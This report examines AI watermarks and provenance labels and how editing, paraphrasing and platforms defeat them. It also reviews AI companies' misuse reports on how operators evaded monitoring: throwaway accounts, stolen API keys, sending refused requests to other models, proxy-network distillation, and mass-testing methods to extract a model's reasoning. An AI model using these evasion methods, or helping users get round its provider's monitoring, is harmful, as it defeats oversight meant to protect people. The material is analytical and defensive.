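For a simplified example, suppose each word scores 1 with a chance of 0.5 in unmarked text and 0.65 in marked text. By the formula above, 0.65 is about what one round gives when the model has two or three equally likely words to choose from. The detector adds up the scores of all *n* words to get a total, *S*, and calculates how far it is above chance:

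*z* = (*S* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4).

An unmarked 200-word text scores 100 on average, and a marked one scores 130. This gives *z* = (130 − 100)/√50 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high by chance.

If a student replaces half the words, the 100 she keeps score 65 on average and the 100 she writes score 50, so the total is 115 and *z* is about 2.1. About 1 in 50 unmarked texts would score at least 115, so a university that treated that score as proof would accuse many innocent students.

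The table assumes that the detector flags a text when *z* is at least 4, which roughly 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts would reach.

| Marked text | Average score | Average by chance | Average *z* | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | about 60% |
| 200 words, half replaced | 115 | 100 | 2.1 | about 3% |
| 800 words, unedited | 520 | 400 | 8.5 | nearly 100% |
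| 800 words, half replaced | 460 | 400 | 4.2 | about 60% |

A watermark can survive more editing in a longer text because the extra score grows in proportion to the number of words, while the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. If a share *s* of the marked words survives, the average *z* is 0.3*s*√*n*. A text with half its marked words left must be four times as long as an unedited one to give the same *z*, and one with a tenth left must be 100 times as long. In this example that would be 20,000 words, far longer than most essays.

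The calculation assumes that the words' scores are independent and that replacing a word affects only its own score. Repeated phrases break the first assumption, because the same word in the same context gets the same score each time. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by counting each repeated combination of word and context only once.

The second assumption matters more. If each word's score depends on the four words before it, changing one word also spoils the scores of the next four. A word keeps its score only if it and the four words before it are unchanged. When someone replaces half the words at random, the chance of that is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. The average *z* for the 800-word text then drops to about 0.3, and a text would need more than 200,000 words to reach 4.2. But if they rewrite the first half and leave the second half alone, nearly all the scores in the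 second half survive.

A detector can search a document for the passage with the strongest watermark signal. It then needs a stricter threshold, because the more passages it checks, the more likely one is to score high by chance.

Basing each choice on fewer preceding words would also help the watermark survive editing. Luan and colleagues tested their watermark with one, two and four words of context, and the version with one kept the most signal after editing. However, short contexts recur more often, and Dathathri and colleagues explain that repeatedly using the same random numbers can harm the writing, for instance by causing loops. Their software avoids this by leaving the watermark out when a context repeats.

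### How much editing real watermarks survive

Light editing does limited damage to a watermark. *ByteMark* (2026) tested watermarked texts after randomly deleting about 15% of their words or inserting random tokens equal to 15% of their length. A randomly chosen edited SynthID text still scored higher than a randomly chosen human text at least 99.8% of the time. A detector could still catch fewer than 99.8% of edited texts, because a threshold chosen for unedited texts may be too high for edited ones.

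Luan and colleagues tested several watermarks that favour a secret set of "green" tokens. Their own watermark, VOW, caught 99.4% of unedited texts of 200 tokens and wrongly flagged six of a million unmarked texts. After they replaced 30% of the nouns, verbs and similar words with synonyms, VOW and several of the others still caught more than 85% of sufficiently long texts, at a false positive rate of 1%.

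Paraphrasing by an AI model did much more damage. VOW's recall fell below 10%, and none of the watermarks remained reliable. Luan and colleagues concluded that watermark checks are best suited to text that is still relatively intact.

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, cite a study by Liang and colleagues in which SynthID-Text's recall, the share of watermarked texts it detects, fell from 99.8% on unedited text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT reduced recall to below 30% for every watermark in that study.

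In Tamim and Khan's test of an open-source version of SynthID-Text, 58 of 59 paraphrases lost a watermark that the detector had found in the original. The 59 paraphrases came from only six original texts, which weakens the evidence. The detector had given uncertain results for the other 24 of the 30 marked texts even before editing. Liang and colleagues found a recall of nearly 100% on unedited text, so those uncertain results probably reflect Tamim and Khan's setup rather than SynthID-Text in general, and Google's own detector may do much better.

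Better detectors may recover some of the accuracy lost to editing. *Stability-Aware Feature Design for Robust Watermark Detection in Machine-Generated Text* (2026) describes one that combines 20 features of a text. After eight rounds of paraphrasing, it ranked a marked text above an unmarked one about 91% of the time. However, the texts were 1,500 tokens long, and the paraphrasing had badly damaged their quality. A detector that ranks texts this well can still miss many marked ones if its threshold is strict enough that it rarely flags unmarked text.

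There don't seem to be any published removal rates for Claude's watermark. Anthropic says only that light editing probably won't remove it completely and that replacing every word will. It also hasn't published its detector's thresholds, as Every notes.

### What EU law requires

The EU's marking requirement comes from Article 50 of its AI Act. According to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed the accompanying code of practice by the end of July, and 266 by 18 November. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the part for providers.

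The European Commission lets signatories rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies must prove that their own methods are adequate.

According to the law firm PLMJ, the code recommends signed metadata and an invisible, hard-to-remove watermark. A provider can also keep a log of its output and compare suspicious texts with it, but a log alone is not enough. Dathathri and colleagues note that logging also raises privacy concerns, because the provider has to store everything its model writes.

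A text watermark that one paraphrase can erase does not seem "difficult to remove". But Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires methods to be robust only as far as is technically feasible, so a provider can argue that current text watermarks are the best available.

The Commission's final guidelines exempt standard editing, including grammar correction and translation, from marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). Summaries still need a mark, as do paraphrases that change the meaning, style or structure, according to the Irish law firm William Fry.

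Claude watermarks its translations, so a press office that uses it only to translate gets a watermark that EU law doesn't require. Anthropic could try to recognise translations and leave them unmarked, but people might then disguise other requests as translations.

Anthropic says it marks text worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region.

### How Claude users reacted

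The announcement in August angered some users. *Anthropic’s AI watermark has already spawned tools to remove it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions, and that US searches for "AI watermark remover" rose by 60% in a week. The most popular removal tool had more than 4,500 stars on the software-sharing site GitHub by 13 August and more than 14,000 by 19 August. Its developer, Guillaume Meyer, said the first version took about five hours to build.

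SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) reports that many of these tools only removed metadata or hidden characters. Claude's text watermark uses neither. Removing it takes substantial rewriting, and Meyer was among the developers who admitted that this part didn't work yet. According to Stanciuc, his tool could rewrite text by 19 August, but with no guarantee that the watermark was gone.

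Nobody could check the developers' claims because Anthropic hadn't released a detector. Anthropic also didn't explain until 14 August that the watermark adds nothing to the text, so the developers who targeted hidden characters had to guess. Their guess had some basis, because in July the software engineer Sean Goedecke had suspected both OpenAI and Anthropic of sometimes using unusual Unicode characters. But people who relied on these developers' tools may have submitted text with the watermark intact.

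The figures don't show how many people tried to evade the watermark. GitHub stars measure developers' interest, and people may search for a remover because they are curious or saw it in the news. Stanciuc doesn't say how many people cancelled. Those who cancelled to use another company's chatbot are an example of displacement, though that chatbot may also add a watermark.

### Are text watermarks worth having?

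In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, Goedecke (2026) mainly argues that people can remove a watermark by having an AI model that doesn't add one reword the text. He also expects that a public detector would let people keep changing a text until it passes, and that common standards would force companies to reveal too much about how their watermarks work.

Other critics worry about honest users. Meyer told Business Insider that he supports labelling content but that the watermark "treats authorship as a binary thing", because it marks text whether Claude wrote it or only helped edit it. *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (Waters, 2026) reports similar concerns about editing, translation and formatting. Anthropic responds that the watermark isn't a claim about authorship.

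Paraphrasing tests support Goedecke's main argument. A watermark can still be useful if many people don't paraphrase. Stephenson and Armstrong found that some students paste AI text straight into assessed work, and ICML's check caught reviewers even though it was easy to get around.

For unedited text, a flag can be very strong evidence. Suppose 1% of a university's 10,000 essays contain unedited Claude text, and Claude's watermark works as well as VOW did on unedited text. The detector would flag about 99 of those 100 essays and probably none of the other 9,900. Even at this low base rate, more than 99.9% of flags would be correct on average. Claude's real figures could be worse, particularly for factual essays.

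If the university allows students to translate their notes with Claude, it still has to ask each flagged student what they did, because a watermark can't show that. But with a watermark, the university can avoid questioning students who never used Claude.

Watermarks also have an advantage for people who write without AI. The detection scores depend on a secret key, not on style, so these writers don't have to avoid words like "delve" or add mistakes to keep from being flagged.

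However, Luan and colleagues showed that someone without the key can forge a watermarked text if the detector reveals enough about individual words. A forger could use such a text to make an innocent writer look guilty. This is a reason, besides the one Goedecke gives, for a provider to limit what its detector reveals and to watch for suspicious patterns of requests.

### What has changed since August

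Anthropic's watermark initially covered only new models. The EU gave providers until 2 December to make older systems comply, PPC Land reports. Anthropic now lists 19 models that mark their text, including some released long before the law took effect. Six of the older models may not mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how they pick words.

Gemini has had a watermark since 2024, and ChatGPT has had one for some EU users since October. Each company has its own key, so Anthropic's detector can't recognise text from ChatGPT or Gemini. Nobody can easily enforce watermarks on open models that people run on their own computers, as Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge. A student who is willing to use such a model can therefore avoid every company's watermark without editing anything.

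Most people still can't check a text for Claude's watermark. AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys (Stellman, 2026, *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*). Anthropic's private preview now also includes some businesses that need to check their own Claude output, and the company plans to widen access.

Wider access to detectors would let a writer check whether Claude's edits left a watermark in her article before she sends it to a publisher. It would also let someone who has paraphrased an essay check whether the watermark is gone. Providers will soon have to deal with this conflict, because the code's requirement that detectors work together takes effect on 2 February 2027.

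## Do labels and watermarks on AI images and video survive sharing?

An AI picture or video can carry a visible logo, a signed record attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the pixels. Some people remove these marks on purpose, but platforms and ordinary software also destroy many of them by accident.

### Three marks and how each gets lost

Anyone can read a visible logo without software. Google's Gemini, for example, puts a small logo in the bottom right corner of its pictures, but someone who crops a picture to fit a square frame may cut the logo off without thinking about it.

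The signed record usually follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The record can show which camera or AI system made the file and which software edited it. The signature reveals any change to the record, but a file that has lost its record looks like one that never had any. The metadata is therefore tamper-proof, as a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database calls it, only in a narrow sense. Besides conversions and screenshots, re-saving a file can remove the record, according to Anthropic. Social networks may also drop it when they re-encode uploads to save space.

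An invisible watermark is a pattern of slight pixel changes that the company's detector can find. It can survive when the metadata is gone, though compression or cropping may weaken it.

### How people removed Sora's logo

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025. Every video had a visible logo and C2PA metadata, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. Within a week, people had posted tutorials on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok showing how to remove the logo, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can* (2025).

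404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* reports that half a dozen websites offered to remove the visible watermark from Sora 2 videos. The reporters tried three, and each removed the logo within seconds. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at UC Berkeley, said the emergence of these sites was predictable, because similar services had appeared within hours of earlier releases.

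The websites show that the logo was easy to remove, but they don't show how many people used them or why. An advertiser may remove it because they dislike the cartoon cloud in the picture, while a scammer may remove it so that the victim believes the video is real. OpenAI could still use its search tools on a video without a logo, but ordinary viewers couldn't.

Rachel Tobac, who runs the security company SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that the metadata would still work against less persistent users but not against dedicated bad actors. She and Farid thought companies should still use watermarks. OpenAI has since discontinued Sora, as AARP's *AI Slop Is Dangerous. Here's How to Detect It* mentions, but other companies' video generators raise the same problem.

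### How often platforms label AI content

Several audits have tested whether platforms label AI content when nobody tries to hide its origin. In October 2025, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, uploaded 516 posts with AI images or videos across five platforms. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and reported the results in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In the newest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, uploaded them to four platforms and checked for automatic labels after 24 hours.

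| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about 50% | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

Across the four platforms, 36 of the 59 uploads in September (61%) got a label. Platforms seem to be improving, but the two audits used different AI tools, and the second had few files and only one account per platform. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% may therefore overstate the improvement.

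Whether a file got a label depended heavily on which tool had made it and where the researchers posted it. Platforms labelled all seven uploads from Gemini but only one of seven from Kling AI, a video and image generator. Instagram and X labelled a picture from ChatGPT, but TikTok did not. Someone who posts a ChatGPT picture of a flooded high street on TikTok could therefore share an unlabelled fake without doing anything to evade labelling.

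Of the 17 files, 15 carried a machine-readable signal when the researchers uploaded them, so missing signals explain only a few of these failures. Some platforms didn't look for a signal or didn't act on it. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes read the metadata for internal purposes without showing users a label.

Even when a post is labelled, the label may be hard to see. Instagram showed 60% of its AI labels directly and put the rest in the post's description, where a viewer has to tap to find them.

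Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts, as a user might before sharing them elsewhere. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools could read, which suggests that invisible watermarks survived better than metadata. Only TikTok consistently added a record of its own AI label to the downloaded file. If someone downloads the flooded street from one network and posts it on another, the second network will probably miss it if it checks only for metadata, although OpenAI's checker may still recognise it.

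### Labels on the deepfakes people actually see

The uploads show how platforms treat marked files, but many people who post deepfakes don't want them labelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 500 by hand. They found 75 deepfakes, fakes that a viewer could take for real. Of these, 43 came from searches on sensitive subjects such as war, floods and politicians, and only 14 of those (33%) had a label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views.

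Labels were more common on posts found by searching for words such as "aigenerated". People who say openly that they use AI have little reason to remove marks, so some of the difference may come from other users removing them to avoid being labelled. But people who are open about using AI are also more likely to add a label themselves, and the researchers couldn't separate the two explanations.

Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports even less labelling of misleading content, with no label on more than 83% of the AI-generated misinformation it found on TikTok and YouTube.

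Both studies could count only the AI content that the researchers recognised. Rijsbosch and colleagues found no clear sign of AI in five posts that had an AI label, so they may have missed other convincing fakes that had no label.

### Could a watermark be impossible to remove?

Even if platforms preserved every watermark, some people would still remove them. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) prove that "strong" watermarks are impossible under certain assumptions. A strong watermark is one that nobody with limited computing power could remove without seriously harming the quality of the output. The proof covers text as well as images, and applies even if the person removing the watermark has no key and doesn't know how it works.

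The first assumption is that the person can judge quality, meaning that for a request *x* and a result *y*, they can find a quality score *Q*(*x*, *y*) between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is realistic because judging a picture is usually no harder than making one, and the AI model itself may be able to judge the result.

The second is that the person can make small random changes, and that each has a reasonable chance of producing a version *y*′ that is at least as good:

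*Q*(*x*, *y*′) ≥ *Q*(*x*, *y*).

The changes don't have to succeed every time, because the person can discard any that make the result worse.

The third is that a path of such small changes must connect the good results. A long enough series of these changes must also end at a result that no longer depends on the starting point, which mathematicians call mixing.

The proof also relies on a low false positive rate, which any useful watermark needs. The detector can flag only a small share of all the good pictures of a flooded street, or it would flag pictures from people who never used the AI. After enough changes, the picture is effectively a random good one, with no connection to the key. If the false positive rate is *f*, the detector will miss the picture with a probability of about 1 − *f*, or about 99% when *f* is 1%.

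The assumptions can fail if a request has only one good answer, since any change would make that answer worse. But a watermark wouldn't work in that case either, because watermarking requires several good answers to choose from.

The theorem does not cover how long the process takes, what it costs or how much skill it requires. It guarantees only a picture of equal quality, which may differ from the original. That is enough for someone who needs any convincing picture of a flood, but someone who wants to keep a particular scene or face exactly as it was can change much less.

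*Removing the Watermark Is Not Enough* (Goonatilake and Ateniese, 2026) measured some of these drawbacks. Ateniese also co-authored the theorem. The share of watermarks removed ranged from about 1% to 100% across six published removal methods. The method based on the theorem needed 50 rounds of changes per image, so slow that the researchers ran it on only part of their collection. In one test it removed the watermark from all 150 images, but only 64 stayed within the researchers' limit for how much an image could differ from the original. The other 86 don't contradict the theorem, because an image can differ from the original and still be just as good.

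Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks are still useful because they can withstand a known set of ordinary edits and make deception harder, even if they won't stop a determined person.

### Removal can leave traces

Someone who removes a watermark to pass a picture off as real also has to hide the removal. For each of the six removal methods, Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a detector to tell processed images from ordinary ones. With a target false positive rate of 1%, every detector caught at least 99% of the processed images. A single detector trained on all six methods caught 97.6%.

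They also ran five of the methods on 150 watermarked images each. An image counted as a success only if it lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the detector for that method. Only one of the 750 images met all three conditions.

The detectors look for signs that an image has been processed, whether or not its watermark is gone. One method removed only about 1% of watermarks, but the detector for that method flagged more than 99% of the images it produced. Light, harmless AI processing could also set off the detectors, and did so for between 0.4% and 4% of images in a separate check.

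A 1% false positive rate is also too high for screening a whole platform. If users had removed watermarks from 1 in 1,000 uploaded images, only about 9% of flags would be correct. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about half would be.

Sharing weakens these traces as well. Recall for the method that Goonatilake and Ateniese studied most closely fell to 70% on images that had been JPEG-compressed again, as often happens when images are uploaded to social networks. They suggest training detectors on recompressed images but haven't tested whether that would solve the problem.

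People could also adapt to the trace detectors. When the researchers altered one method's output to fool a particular detector, 99.97% of the images got past it, but a newly trained detector could tell them from ordinary images almost perfectly. Defenders may therefore be able to catch up if they can get examples of the new output. They could lose that advantage, because the researchers also prove that an idealised remover could leave no trace.

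In *RemTraceNet*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors for 23 kinds of image processing and got an average recall of 83% to 88% at a false positive rate of 1%. They set the thresholds on the test images, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic. Twelve of the 23 were basic changes to the image signal or its geometry, which people may also make for innocent reasons. A flag from one of those detectors would justify a closer look at the picture but wouldn't prove that anyone had tried to remove a watermark.

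### AI marks on real pictures

People can also put an AI mark on something real. Annie Lab (2025), a fact-checking project, warned of this when it examined a viral video with the logo of Google's video generator Veo. The logo alone wasn't conclusive, but Annie Lab then found a separate record from Google confirming that the company's AI had made the video.

A signed record is harder to fake than a logo, because a forger would need to produce a valid signature. But even a genuine record can mislead, because Claude may add one that names an AI company when it converts the file of a real photograph for someone. Yang and colleagues list forgery among the known attacks on invisible watermarks.

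A false AI mark could help someone discredit genuine evidence. Legal scholars use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars get when the public knows that videos are easy to fake. RMIT University's *The Repost #07* (2025) mentions an Australian politician who tried to discredit real footage of himself snorting a white substance. An AI logo on a copy of such footage would make the denial more believable.

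Detectors that look for general signs of AI can cause the same harm by mistake. In spring 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five such detectors on 15 real photos related to the war between the US and Iran. Two made no errors, but the worst misclassified six of the photos as AI-generated.

A photographer whose real picture gets an AI label may have trouble removing the label. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that only Pinterest and Vimeo let users appeal when human-made work was wrongly labelled as AI. YouTube now lets creators remove labels that its new internal detection system adds, but not those based on more reliable signals.

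### What a missing mark can tell you

Suppose 30% of the realistic flood pictures in a feed are AI-made, and the platform labels 61% of those and none of the real ones. An unlabelled picture then has about a 14% chance of being AI-made. If the platform labels only 33% of the AI pictures, the chance is about 22%. A missing label makes a picture somewhat less likely to be AI-made, but falls far short of proving it is real.

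In practice, a missing mark may be even weaker evidence that an image or video is real, because people who want to deceive are the most likely to remove marks or choose a tool that doesn't add them. Viewers may not take this into account. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research showing that AI labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI posts that aren't labelled.

Viewers often can't check for themselves whether something is AI-generated. In *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies in August 2026. Seven had no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised all the test images from the company's own AI tool.

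### Laws against removing marks

China has the most direct ban on tampering with AI labels. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, forbid people to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a required label, or to give others tools for doing so. That would cover a logo-removal website and someone who puts a false label on a real video.

California puts most of the responsibility on companies. Its AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026 for AI providers with at least a million monthly users. They must offer a public detector and add a hidden mark that is as hard to remove as is technically feasible. From 1 January 2027, a 2025 amendment, AB 853, will also bar large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data where keeping it is technically feasible. This addresses the accidental losses that Rijsbosch and colleagues found, which a ban on malicious removal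 would not cover.

EU law requires AI companies to mark AI-generated content. It also requires people who make deepfakes with AI to disclose this, unless they are acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. EU election guidelines recommend, but do not require, that large platforms keep labels when users reshare content. Advertisers face stricter requirements. *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026) reports that some ads now need a visible AI label in the EU, India, China and New York.

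On 2 December 2026, Instagram announced that it would stop recommending realistic AI images and videos whose creators hadn't labelled them. The company admits that its systems will make mistakes and lets creators ask for a review, according to *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026).

The penalty should encourage creators to label their posts, but it may also give some a stronger reason to remove the marks. In August, the only detection methods Instagram named were signals from Meta's own AI tools and industry-standard marks. If Instagram still depends on those, it will mostly catch creators who left the marks in place and forgot to add a label, while those who removed every mark will still be recommended.

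## What do AI companies' misuse reports show about users who try not to be noticed?

The company whose AI wrote a social media post has the conversation that produced it, while the social network has only the post. In these conversations, users sometimes ask outright for help hiding what they are doing. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish accounts of people they have caught, with a lot of detail about how those people tried to avoid notice.

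### How a case gets into a report

An investigation may start with the company's own detection software or with a tip, often from another company. Many requests look innocent, such as translating a message or fixing code, so investigators look for patterns across a user's activity. They also search for other accounts run by the same people and for online posts that match what the AI wrote. The company then bans the accounts and publishes some of the cases.

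By October 2025, OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks in under two years (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 40 cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic says these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse, and they involve a tiny share of the millions of accounts it bans.

### Hiding that AI wrote the text

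Many people treat long dashes as a sign of AI writing. In 2025 a scam operation, probably based in Cambodia, told ChatGPT to leave them out. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes two more networks that did something similar. One published articles in support of an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. At least one was almost identical to ChatGPT's version, but without the dashes.

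The other network, probably Russian, wrote about African politics and asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and avoid dashes. In one of its articles on a Ghanaian news site, someone had deleted the dashes, leaving garbled sentences.

Removing em dashes may keep readers and editors from noticing that AI wrote a text, just as deleting "delve" may help a scholar hide AI use. It does not hide the text from OpenAI, which has both the original and the request to change it. OpenAI started investigating the second network after a lead from Meta, so the dashes did not affect its decision to investigate. A request to remove dashes is also weak evidence of bad intent, because many honest writers dislike them or worry that readers will think AI wrote their work.

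Some operators didn't bother to hide their use of AI. A network that probably came from China left so many traces of AI in its posts about the South China Sea that OpenAI named it "Nine—emdash Line", after the nine-dash line that marks China's claims there.

The Russian operation "Stop News" is a better test of adaptation, because OpenAI could compare its behaviour before and after it was exposed. When OpenAI first reported on it in October 2024, the operation was using an unusually large number of AI images. After it returned, it mostly generated text. The French agency VIGINUM also found that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically since OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators may have wanted to be less conspicuous, but they had also started making videos with other companies' tools and may have preferred those.

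### Hiding who is behind an account

OpenAI's June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up for ChatGPT with temporary email addresses. The developer used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, then abandoned the account. This leaves very little history for a monitor that judges each account separately. OpenAI still found the accounts through its large-scale detection of cyber abuse, but didn't explain what linked them. The developer had pasted code and error messages into the chats, which revealed a lot about the malware and the servers behind it.

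Opening new accounts does little to hide a user whose requests still look the same. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake political news, but their software always asked for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic lists this format among the signs of the operation and has built detection around the operation's behaviour.

Other operators use stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use an AI service. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political organisations ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys and mixed his or her requests with those of the real owners. To a monitor, this looks like a legitimate customer's activity, and blocking the key may cut off the victim. People also steal keys to resell them or to use AI at someone else's expense.

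Some people carefully hide their account details but then reveal who they are in the conversation. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so operators working for Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they belonged to and what their jobs were.

Users can also expose their operations by asking AI for help with office work. One network, probably from China, had ChatGPT draft a performance review that described how it set up and ran its fake social media accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes operators who asked for help with work reports that revealed their security precautions. These people were trying to hide from social networks, and apparently gave little thought to being noticed by OpenAI.

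### Using several companies' models

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. OpenAI found a hashtag from the report and matching memes online, but hardly anyone had responded to them.

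The user's other reports mentioned Chinese AI models that the operators ran themselves. One of those models may have planned the campaign, but people could also have planned it without AI. If the user had also taken the status report elsewhere, OpenAI might have had no reason to think the campaign went ahead despite its refusal.

Anthropic's report describes a clearer response to monitoring. A platform let life scientists use Claude from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve. Some of its users were virologists whose research could help with vaccines but could also make viruses more dangerous. The platform's developers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Before releasing changes, they ran a test that failed if any of those requests reached Claude.

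This is displacement built into software, and Anthropic could easily mistake it for deterrence.

Using several models isn't always a way to hide, though. A Chinese app studio used Claude to write messages for more than 4,700 fake people on its dating apps. At least 25,000 real people talked to them in two weeks. The studio had told these users they would meet only humans. Models from other companies made profile pictures and suggested replies for paid workers, who handled the video calls. Claude doesn't generate images, so even a studio with nothing to hide might have needed another model.

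Splitting the operation across AI companies still made the deception harder to spot, because each company could see only its own part and the instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play app. Other operators split the work within one company's service. The people behind a 2025 espionage campaign, for example, divided their attacks into small tasks.

### Coming back after a ban

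OpenAI banned accounts connected to a Philippine marketing company that was flooding social media with political comments. It believed the same people then tried several times to return, based on technical and behavioural signs that it doesn't describe.

STORM-2035, an operation probably linked to Iran, returned more cautiously after its ban in August 2024. It had previously produced material for X, Instagram and several websites, but the new accounts wrote only for X. The operators also seemed to try harder to keep different parts of their work separate. They may still have made a mistake, because an account that usually posted in English about Scotland also posted in Spanish about Gaza.

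The operator of the platform for life scientists regained access to Claude within days of a ban in May 2026 and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary Claude subscriptions under new identities.

A banned user can also go to a different company. One influence operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024 had links to an operation that Anthropic later found on Claude. OpenAI discovered the connection only because Anthropic had published its case. In Kenya, a tip from OpenAI about a returning user led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political posts. Without this sharing, each company might have assumed that its own ban had stopped the activity.

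### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that its automated system had detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account and that human reviewers had considered telling the police. They decided not to because they saw no credible and imminent planning. Police later confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

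OpenAI then disclosed that she had a second account. Canadian Press (2026) reported that the company found it only after police named her, and that the account had got past the systems meant to stop banned users from opening new ones. OpenAI gave the police information about this account too.

OpenAI promised to get better at detecting people who evade bans and to set up direct contacts in Canada. It also changed its threshold for contacting the police so that it would now refer a similar case to them, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*.

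The second account shows a weakness of bans. The warning signs were in the first account, and unless a company can link a new account to the old one, the person starts again with a clean record. The second account doesn't show that ChatGPT helped with the attack, or that she was trying to hide a plan. People who lose an account may just want to keep using the service.

With its lower threshold for contacting the police, OpenAI will probably report more people who would never have hurt anyone. Its software for detecting banned users who return could also mistake a relative on the same computer for the banned user.

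### Networks that copy a model

The largest cases involve distillation, in which developers train one AI model on the answers of another. Companies often do this legitimately with their own models. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of secretly doing it with Claude, which it doesn't offer in China. It says the labs generally used proxy services, which route requests through large numbers of accounts opened with false identities and stolen or fake payment cards. Anthropic gives figures for five of the labs.

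| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | nearly 5,000 in the first of two main pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | not given |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | over 1,500 |

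That is about 190 million exchanges in total. The account figures for Moonshot and Zhipu each come from a ten-day period, so dividing the exchanges in the table by the number of accounts would be misleading.

Anthropic reports that during ten days of its activity, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. That is about 56 per account, or six a day. An ordinary user could easily send that many, so a limit on each account's use would not have stopped this. At its peak, Alibaba used more than 3,500 accounts for nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account, which should be much easier to notice.

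To find these networks, Anthropic looks for unusual activity and for account details that point to a proxy service. It then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation so that it can act against the whole network instead of banning accounts one at a time. It also uses classifiers to look for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning, which is especially useful for training another model.

Anthropic doesn't say which clues exposed which lab. In Alibaba's case, one clue may have been the identical instruction its software added to every request. Repeated text like this can link accounts with different names, addresses and payment cards.

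When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a single account's traffic may come from more than one organisation, and banning a proxy network can disrupt several labs at once.

Zhipu wanted to copy the hacking skills of Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards made the results worse. Its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

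Another lab sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different method for extracting its reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful methods in a larger campaign. If each method had a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, about 12 of the 12,000 would succeed. A monitor that blocks nearly every attempt can therefore still miss enough for a persistent user to find a method that works.

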